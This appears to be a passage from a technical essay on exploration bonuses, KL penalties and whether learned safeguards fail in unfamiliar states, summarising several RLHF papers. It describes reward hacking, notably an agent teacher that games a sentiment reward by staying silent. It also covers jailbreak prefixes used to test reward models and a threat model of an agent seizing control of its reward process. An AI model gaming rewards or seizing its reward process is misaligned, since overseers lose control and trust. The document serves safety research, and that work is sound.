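In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that this bonus does not lead agents to seek out untested states, because a reward model trained with it leads to the same set of policies as one trained without it.

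This is because comparisons depend only on differences between scores. If the reward model adds 100 points to the score of every response to a prompt, it fits the comparisons as well as before, and the best achievable value rises by 100 points, which increases the bonus. But the policy stays the same, because a constant added to every score cancels when dividing by Z. The bonus doesn't push the reward model to change the differences between scores, and only those differences affect the policy.

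The proof makes this exact. Apart from such a constant, any set of scores equals β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where π is the policy that the scores produce. The best achievable value is then

β ln Σ π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) = β ln Σ π(y) = β ln 1 = 0

for every policy, so the bonus cannot favour one policy over another.

Under related measures of divergence, this kind of bonus does have an effect, but it discourages exploration. For the Hellinger distance, for example, the bonus reduces to Σ π_ref(y) × √(π(y)/π_ref(y)), leaving out constants. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that copies it gets a bonus of 1, a policy that splits its probability evenly gets 0.89, and one that swaps the two probabilities gets 0.60. The bonus is thus highest for the policy that explores least. Li and colleagues prove the same for a wide family of divergences,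 including the forward KL divergence, in which the policy and the reference swap roles.

Li and colleagues base their correction on a definition of optimism in which a bonus should raise the probability of a response more when earlier policies have produced it less often. They use the reference policy to stand in for those earlier policies. In its simplest form under a KL penalty, the corrected bonus is −Σ π_ref(y) × π(y), which lowers the return for repeating responses the reference policy already writes. The three policies above now get −0.82, −0.50 and −0.18, so the one furthest from the reference gets the highest bonus. In practice, they apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, so that it does not make preferred responses less likely.

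They tested the bonuses on two open language models with three rounds of training each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting version, with another model as the judge. The last column is for the simplest version of the corrected bonus:

| Model and divergence | No bonus | Original bonus | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, KL | 78.4 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
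| Mistral, Hellinger | 72.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Mistral, forward KL | 51.1 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| Llama, KL | 73.1 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Llama, Hellinger | 71.1 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama, forward KL | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.7 |

The original bonus made no difference under KL, as the lemma implies, and usually made results worse under the other divergences. The corrected bonus improved results by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points over no bonus. It led the models to write responses that were less likely under the reference policy, though the variety of their wording hardly changed.

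The gains were larger on hard mathematics. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 training problems that the reference model could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. Averaged over three tests, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9 per cent to between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent, depending on the version of the bonus. These results are consistent with the expectation that a bonus for leaving the reference policy should help most where that policy rarely finds the answer.

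In the main experiments, the bonus worked best when it was between a hundredth and a millionth of the size of the main training loss. A larger bonus made the results worse. The experiments do not show how a strong bonus would affect a model's safety.

Some earlier methods with a similar theoretical basis nevertheless worked in practice. Li and colleagues attribute this to approximations or adjustments that changed the bonus. Two of these methods ended up lowering the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which does encourage exploration.

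### How long it takes to find a rare answer

The formula for π* gives the policy that training would reach with unlimited data. Reaching it can take very long, because a model has to write a response before anyone can score it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use the term "passive exploration" for relying on a model's own randomness to produce new responses.

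They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. They prove that when β is below about 0.087, online DPO can fail to come close to the best policy for as many as

½ × e^(1/(8β))

rounds of comparisons. This bound is about 6 rounds with β at 0.05, 134,000 with β at 0.01, and 36 billion with β at 0.005. A smaller β allows the best policy to lie further from the reference, but does nothing to help the model find it. The failure is not certain, but its probability stays above a fixed level however small β is.

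Xie and colleagues' remedy adds one term to the training objective to lower the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to a measure of how varied the candidate policies are and to the inverse square of the permitted shortfall, rather than exponentially with 1/β. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many rounds. This guarantee assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that training finds the true optimum of an objective that may be hard to optimise. In a preliminary experiment, the method matched versions of DPO without this term while using much less preference data.

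The same argument applies to responses that the designers would not want. With a small β and a flawed reward, the best policy may heavily favour an exploit that the reference policy almost never produces. Passive training could then run for a long time without finding the exploit, and the KL penalty would appear to be working. An exploration bonus can make training find it sooner without any change to β. Xie and colleagues did not test this, but their proof does not depend on whether a highly rewarded response is desirable.

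### Who still uses the penalty

Many developers still train with a KL penalty, but others have weakened or dropped it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, reports that most papers include one. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) penalises departure from a fixed reference. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, does the same, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) sets β to 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, on the grounds that editing leaves the model fewer options, so its outputs collapse more easily into a narrow set.

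*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty. Its developers reason that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Their model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30 to 50 per cent as they added a series of techniques, but they did not test removing the penalty separately. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that dropping the penalty encourages exploration but risks letting the model drift into incoherent or irrelevant answers.

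Memory limits can also rule out a KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics questions whose developers removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of their two processors.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising the KL weight β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but led to much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, because the model stayed too close to its starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a β of only 0.001 when training language models on school mathematics problems. These weights are not directly comparable, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and other methods do not. The published recipes also don't show what the leading laboratories do. DAPO's developers complain that the technical reports on the best reasoning models conceal key details.

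A small β also preserves less variety than the formula suggests. Two correct answers with the same reward should keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, yet trained models often produce only a few of the correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the limits of real networks, which may be unable to represent the ideal policy and so end up with an imperfect one. Suppose one reachable policy is correct 98 per cent of the time and has a divergence of 1 from the reference, while a much narrower one is correct 99 per cent of the time and has a divergence of 5. If the score is accuracy minus β times divergence, the varied policy scores higher when β is 0.01 (0.97 against 0.94), but the narrow one scores higher when β is 0.001 (0.985 against 0.979).

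*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards narrow behaviour to maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. Weakening it can either make a model explore more or leave it repeating a few answers. A novelty bonus makes exploration the more likely result. If there is no KL penalty (β = 0), κ/β has no finite value, and only the task reward and the details of the training algorithm limit the bonus's effect.

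### Drift by small steps

One of those details is clipping, which limits how much a single round of training can change the policy. Many recipes, including the one Dai and colleagues started from, combine clipping with a KL penalty, but clipping measures change from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses.

Clipping usually stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20 per cent. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise to only about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because a 20 per cent rise would take it past 1. This holds back unlikely tokens, so DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent to encourage exploration and leaves the lower limit at 20 per cent.

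These limits compound, as does a distance limit measured from an open-ended system's most recent behaviour. At a factor of 1.2 per round, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to more than 0.5 in 35 rounds. At 1.28, it takes 26. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference instead depends on how far the policy is from that reference, however slowly it got there. If there are only two possible tokens, raising the rare one from 0.001 to 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.76β, which continues to apply for as long as the policy stays there.

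A KL penalty can also allow drift if its reference moves, because it then stabilises each step without tying the policy to its original behaviour. In one set of experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* penalises departure from the policy that produced the latest responses, since the models train from scratch and have no earlier version to serve as a reference. The penalty was still useful, as GRPO's error rose without it during training on tasks with sparse rewards.

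Other methods start with a fixed reference and replace it later. Li and colleagues' training algorithm can optionally use each round's policy as the next reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes ProRL, a method that periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Without these resets, the KL penalty for moving away from the original model would grow until it dominated training, and learning would stall.

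After each reset, the KL penalty no longer counts the distance the policy has already moved. If training reaches the best policy before every reset, and the rewards and bonuses stay the same, each phase multiplies the probabilities by exp[(r + κb)/β]. The result after n phases is the same as that of a single phase with the penalty weight cut to β/n. In the three-response example with κ/β at 0.5, the rare response's probability would reach 2.4 per cent after one phase, 33 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three, even with κ and β unchanged.

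This assumes the bonus still measures surprisal under the original reference. If the developers recalculate the bonus from each new reference, the rare response reaches 2.4, 10 and 20 per cent after the same three phases, and approaches one third without passing it.

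## Are learned safeguards weaker in untested situations?

A KL penalty can restrain a novelty bonus only if the reference policy gives sensible probabilities in the states that the bonus leads to. Reference policies, reward models and cost predictors all learn from data, and any of them may be wrong where the data run out. The worry that curious agents end up where their safeguards are weakest combines four claims:

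1. An exploration bonus favours states that are rare in the agent's own experience.
2. Those states are also rare in the data that trained the safeguards.
3. Safeguards make more errors in such states.
4. The errors matter, because they let through harm that the safeguards would otherwise have stopped.

The conclusion requires all four claims to be true. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the conclusion has about a 41 per cent chance.

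### Rare for the agent, rare for the safeguard

Bonuses favour states that are rare in the agent's experience almost by definition, although noise and badly chosen features can distort what the agent treats as rare. These states are less certain to be rare in a safeguard's training data, because the agent and the safeguard often learn from different data, as with the maze agent and the cost predictor that saw only the first ten junctions.

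There is some reason to expect that language models rewarded for novelty will end up where learned safeguards are weaker. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy in online training gradually produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores can become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. This drift happens even without a novelty bonus, and a bonus for moving away from the reference policy should speed it up.

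Suppose a reward model was trained on 10,000 answers, of which ten used geometry. The policy also starts out using geometry in one of every 1,000 answers, but an exploration bonus then raises that share to 30 per cent. After a few thousand answers, the policy has produced many that use geometry, and a count-based bonus for them has mostly faded. The reward model still has only ten examples of geometry, and it now scores nearly a third of the policy's answers based on them.

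Developers can narrow this gap by having people compare the new answers and retraining the reward model on those comparisons. The survey also recommends watching for answers that receive unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

The match between policy and reward model matters even before any drift. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a trained policy can turn out much worse if its reward model is built on a language model of a different lineage, even when that reward model has the highest score on a benchmark.

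### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Tests of reward models provide the most direct evidence on whether safeguards err more in unfamiliar situations. Researchers give a reward model a good and a bad answer to the same question and record how often it scores the good one higher, which random guessing would do 50 per cent of the time.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model on the same data. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer to a language model. An implicit one, the kind that direct preference optimisation produces, takes its score from β ln(π/π_ref), so it depends on how much more likely the trained model is than the reference to write the answer. The researchers built both kinds from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained one set on general chat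 and another on mathematics, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar material:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
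| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Accuracy usually fell on unfamiliar material, sometimes to the level of guessing. But the implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code than on chat, and the explicit models trained on mathematics did slightly better on the different set. The tests vary in difficulty, so a change in accuracy isn't always due to unfamiliarity. For example, people may disagree about which of two chat answers is better, while a mathematics answer is usually right or wrong.

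The paraphrased and translated answers give the cleanest comparison, because the questions and the meaning of the answers stayed the same. On these answers, the explicit models' error rate rose from about 25 to 34 per cent. The drop from 97.1 to 50.5 per cent is also hard to explain by difficulty alone, since models trained on chat ranked three in four pairs of chat answers correctly.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed the wording or format of a standard set of test questions in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. They paraphrased text, added typing errors, put quotation marks around answers and renamed variables in code. In the standard mathematics questions, correct answers always appeared in one format and wrong answers in another. When the researchers swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95 to 73 per cent. Of seven models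 of the same type, the one that originally scored highest lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

These researchers also trained a reward model of their own to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with a paraphrase ỹ and a human score s, training minimised

(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(ỹ))²

where R is the reward model's score and α is a weight, which they set to 10. If the model scores the original correctly at 4 but the paraphrase at 3, the first term is zero and the second adds 10. The training data contained only paraphrases, but the model also became steadier under other changes:

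| Test questions | Standard model, original | Standard model, changed | Steadier model, original | Steadier model, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The safety questions test whether a reward model scores a refusal higher when refusing is appropriate. Some of the changes put a known "jailbreak", a text designed to make a language model ignore its restrictions, in front of the request. Under the changes, the standard model's error rate on the safety questions rose from about 15 to 25 per cent. The steadier model lost less accuracy but still ended up slightly less accurate than the standard one. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data contained no examples explicitly about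 safety.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on an older benchmark, but part of the drop may come from its harder format rather than its unfamiliar questions. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 questions came from unpublished conversations between people and language models. Each question also has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent instead of 50. A model that ranks 95 per cent of pairs correctly would beat all three bad answers only about 86 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, which would account for nearly half of the drop.

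The leading models scored between 88 and 97 per cent on that benchmark's safety questions, far above their scores for following precise instructions. But those questions came from an existing published dataset, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would respond to unfamiliar requests.

These experiments tested whether a reward model ranks refusals correctly. They did not measure refusal training, which changes what a language model writes. If developers use a reward model to train refusals, its errors can affect the result, but the trained model may generalise better or worse than the reward model. The experiments also date from 2025 and mostly used small or medium-sized models, so the size of the effect in the leading systems of late 2026 is uncertain.

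### When an error does harm

A higher error rate makes an agent more dangerous only if the safeguard wrongly allows actions in states where harm is possible, and the agent reaches those states often enough for the errors to matter. If a cost predictor instead wrongly marks a harmless room as dangerous, the agent only loses a reward.

An agent that optimises a reward model's score is likely to find bad answers that the model overrates. Suppose there is one good answer, which the model correctly scores 5, and 1,000 bad answers that all deserve 0. The model gives 999 of the bad answers a 0 but gives the last one a 10. If the good answer is paired with each bad one, the model ranks 99.9 per cent of the pairs correctly, yet an agent that finds the overrated answer will prefer it to the good one. The model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in training.

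Wu and colleagues tested whether reward-model errors affect the final answers. A language model wrote 64 responses to each question, the standard and steadier reward models each picked the best one, and another language model compared the two picks. In this and a related test, the steadier model's picks won in up to 59 per cent of cases. The errors therefore did affect the answers, but the comparison measured general quality, not safety.

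Developers have also used novelty rewards in automated testing to find more varied safety failures.

### An imitation of people you trust

The reference policy is often an imitation of human behaviour, learned from text or demonstrations. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why an agent kept close to such an imitation may still behave unlike the people imitated. They studied an ideal imitator that makes the best possible use of its data.

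Suppose a trusted person never goes through the right-hand door, but an imitator gives that action a probability of 0.5 per cent because it can't rule the action out. The person's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005, so the imitation is very good by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes does what the person never would. Training the imitator makes the person's divergence from it small, but this doesn't limit the agent's divergence from the person.

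The previous section's calculation with κ/β took the reference policy's probabilities as given. If the reference gives too much probability to harmful actions in new situations, the same penalty allows more harm than its designers expect.

The ideal imitator considers every program that could be generating the person's actions. A program that is n bits long starts with weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves its weight. The imitator then updates these weights using what the person does. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly.

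The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before. A short program must be able to recognise it, which makes it simple in the technical sense. Once such an event occurs, for any target below the highest achievable reward there is a policy that exceeds the target in expectation and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's lifetime, is less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

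K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the function that turns the agent's history into a total reward, E is the event, and v is the target. ξ is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and the constant d covers the code for a search and a few other steps. The formula does not depend on how safely the imitated people behave.

Cohen and colleagues treat near-maximal reward as a warning sign because real reward functions are imperfect. For example, an advanced agent might get the highest reward by seizing control of the process that assigns rewards. If the KL penalty barely discourages near-maximal reward, it also barely discourages the agent from seizing control in this way.

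### Why the penalty stays small

The proof constructs a rival explanation of the person's behaviour that past data cannot refute:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Make a copy that behaves identically until the event happens, then searches for a policy with very high reward and follows it.
2. The copy is longer than the original by a fixed number of bits, Δ (delta), which is the sum in the theorem. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
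3. Until the event happens, the program and its copy make the same predictions. However much data the imitator receives, the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Do this for every program on the imitator's list. The copies together then have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. When the event happens, the imitator must give the whole course of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most Δ bits.

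Suppose the extra code takes 1,000 bits. The copies' share of the weight could then be as low as 2^(−1,000), effectively zero. But the penalty depends on the logarithm, so it comes to at most 1,000 bits, or about 693 in the natural logarithms used so far. With β at 0.1, the agent loses at most about 69 points of reward. It loses them only once, so the penalty matters less the longer the agent acts. If the new policy earns an extra 0.01 points per step, it makes up for the penalty within about 6,900 steps.

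An agent that learned only by sampling from the imitator would never come across behaviour with a probability of 2^(−1,000). The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, and an agent would need to be good at planning to find it.

More training data helps very little. An event that appears in the data is no longer unprecedented, so more data can leave fewer simple unprecedented events. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, reaching step one billion is unprecedented the first time it happens, and a very short program can recognise it.

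A different measure of distance would not solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability a policy has moved from some courses of action to others, so with a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could move 1 per cent of its probability to a disastrous action that the trusted person never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent makes only reward-maximising actions more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A limit on KL divergence would at least rule out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

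### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and an agent based on the same model played a teacher. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried a KL penalty with a constant weight. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore gave the agent a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The budget rose gradually from zero to this level over the first half of training.

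With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing too, and the rating program scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5. Empty replies are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 1 point, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. A conversation then has room for 6 ordinary exchanges worth 6 points, or 32 empty ones worth 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

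The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Once the transcript showed a silent teacher, the Mixtral model itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could not make the change in spacing or leave every reply empty. It still used nearly all its budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair, or found that teacher more complex and unpredictable:

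| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a 1-in-22,000 outcome certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, including when a student says, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent moved further from the human data than from the model that imitates it. This is their judgement, since they didn't measure how often human teachers respond this way.

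When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the average divergence per token halved. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. The average per token can therefore be low even when one high-divergence change at the start affects everything after it.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, and that the model and training process were too weak to show the full effect. The proof relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. The experiment didn't test this premise, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to optimality. The sample was also small, with three agents at each budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned poorly. The teacher's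 behaviour was unhelpful but not dangerous, and the set-up neither rewarded novelty nor introduced an unprecedented event.

The following is an inference that neither the theorem nor the experiment tests. An ordinary agent can behave normally until an unprecedented event happens, then switch to a reward-seeking policy. An agent with a novelty bonus does not have to wait for such an event, because the bonus rewards it for causing new ones. In the maze, it might open a door that never appears in the imitator's data. If a short program could recognise that event, the theorem would apply from then on.

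The bonus might only make the opportunity come sooner, since simple new events keep happening anyway, if only because time passes. An agent that causes one deliberately also incurs the KL penalty for any unusual actions on the way, and many of the things it finds new may be too complicated to describe briefly. The inference is strongest for an agent that can plan well, explores quickly and has a bonus large enough to outweigh the penalty for its first unusual steps.

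### A reference policy that is too sure of itself

Cohen and colleagues' imitator is a weak restraint in new situations because it leaves so many possibilities open. Other reference policies fail because they are far too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that learn with a KL penalty for departing from an imitation of an expert.

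For each state, the imitation gives an average action μ₀ (mu) and a standard deviation σ₀ for how much the expert's action might vary. A neural network learns both from recordings. σ₀ should be large far from these recordings, because the network has no examples there. In the researchers' tests, it often shrank towards zero instead. The network had used its capacity to fit the recordings, and its training didn't require sensible uncertainty elsewhere.

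If the agent's own policy has an average action μ and a standard deviation σ, its KL divergence from the reference is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the average actions differ by 0.5. The table shows how the divergence grows as the reference becomes more certain. The last column is the term (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², which measures how hard the penalty pulls an action at the agent's average towards the reference's average:

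| Reference's standard deviation σ₀ | KL divergence | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

The two actions differ by the same amount in every row, but as σ₀ approaches zero, the penalty and its effect on training grow without limit. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse final policies. The penalty pulled the agent towards the imitation's average action in states where that average was little more than a guess.

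A large penalty in unfamiliar states may not protect against a curious agent, even if it outweighs the novelty bonus there. Once a robot has left the recorded states, the penalty forces it to follow a bad guess about what to do, which may be dangerous. For example, a robot arm that has learned to push a door might keep pushing after its hand has slipped off the handle.

Setting a minimum for σ₀ prevents the penalty from growing without limit but doesn't make the uncertainty accurate. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the recorded ones. Its uncertainty correctly grows with distance from the recorded states. Agents that used this model as their reference learned much better than agents trained with earlier methods on several difficult walking and hand-control tasks.

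However, this remedy has a safety drawback, because where the reference is uncertain, a KL penalty encourages varied actions and does little to prevent any particular one. The robot no longer follows a bad guess, but it has more freedom in the states that nobody demonstrated. Even with a well-calibrated reference, something else must therefore determine what the agent should do in those states, especially if a novelty bonus draws the agent to them.

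### Harmless novelty and familiar meanings

Most new states are probably harmless, such as the increasingly strange chess problems an open-ended program produces. But a curious agent visits more new states, so it can encounter more harmful ones even if they are rare.

Suppose one new state in 1,000 is harmful, and a safeguard misses 25 per cent of harmful states when they resemble its training data and 38 per cent when they don't. An agent that visits 100 new states meets 0.1 harmful ones on average, and the safeguard misses about 0.04. A curious agent that visits 10,000 meets ten, and the safeguard misses 3.8. Even if the safeguard were as accurate as it is on familiar states, it would miss 2.5. In this example, most of the increase comes from the number of new states visited rather than from the weaker safeguard.

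A state can also be rare on the surface but familiar in meaning. An explicit reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, that tends to represent its meaning. When the model learns that one answer is better than another, the score of a third answer changes in proportion to

h_new · (h_good − h_bad)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose a good answer has h = (1, 0.5) and a bad one has h = (−1, 0.5), so their difference is (2, 0). A translation of the good answer might have h = (0.9, 0.4). Its dot product with the difference is 1.8, so its score rises too. A completely new kind of answer with h = (0, 3) gives 0, so its score doesn't change. This rule assumes that the lists stay fixed during training.

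Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They trained reward models to score four ways of agreeing above four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked all of the paraphrases correctly, but the implicit models, trained on the same examples, ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. The implicit models had learned to give particular words higher scores, and this often lowered the scores of other words with the same meaning. Whether a safeguard handles a rare input correctly therefore depends on its design as well as on the input.

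This reply is strong when only the wording is new, but weaker when the consequences are new. A safeguard may recognise a familiar request in an unfamiliar language but be unable to judge an action whose effects are absent from its data. The explicit models also lost nearly nine points on the paraphrased and translated chat answers, so they are not fully reliable even when only the wording changes.

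### Learning to be careful

An agent can learn that unfamiliar places are harmful on average. Suppose each new room earns a bonus of 0.2, and one in 20 causes damage worth −10. The damage then averages −0.5 per new room, which outweighs the bonus. If the agent can recognise that a room is new, it should learn to stay out. The distillation agents that played near skulls had no comparable penalty to learn from.

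This kind of caution depends on the safeguard that records the damage. If a cost predictor detects only one in five harmful rooms, the average cost the agent learns from falls to 0.1, which is less than the bonus of 0.2, so the agent learns to go in. A weak safeguard can therefore fail to stop a harmful action and also teach the agent that new places are safer than they are.

Designers can avoid some of this by training agents in simulations that correctly record the damage in new rooms, or by penalising novelty in states where the safeguard has little data. Simulation fails if the real dangers differ too much from the simulated ones, and the penalty fails if the measure of novelty overlooks them.

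### Asking instead of guessing

An agent can also ask for help when it reaches a state that its reference policy doesn't cover. Mentee does this by leaving exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar approach for KL penalties, using a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022.

This imitator ranks its explanations of the person's behaviour by current weight. It keeps an explanation if its weight is at least a set fraction, α, of the combined weight of that explanation and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation it kept gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

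Suppose α is 0.2 and three explanations of a teacher's behaviour have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator keeps the first two but drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The explanations give these probabilities to the teacher's next action:

| Action | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
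| Ask a question | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Get help | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |

The ordinary imitator averages all three explanations, so it gives silence a probability of 12 per cent. An agent could make silence certain with a KL divergence from this imitator of only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives silence zero probability, so no agent with a finite limit on its KL divergence from that imitator can choose it.

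If α is small enough, the true explanation very probably always remains among those the imitator keeps. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the real person would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Unlike with an ordinary imitator, this holds even after an unprecedented event. The guarantee assumes that the true explanation was among those the imitator started with.

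The imitator's chance of asking for help falls to zero over time, because the sum of the cubes of these chances over all steps is finite. The fall can be slow. For example, a chance of 1/t^0.4 at step t would satisfy the condition, but after a million steps the imitator would have asked about 6,600 times and would still be asking on about 0.4 per cent of steps.

No one can run the pessimistic imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation. The imitator's caution could also keep a very capable agent from doing useful things that no person has done. A novelty bonus would make this conflict between caution and usefulness worse, since it would keep taking the agent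 to states where the explanations disagree. The agent would then need a person available to answer much more frequent requests for help.
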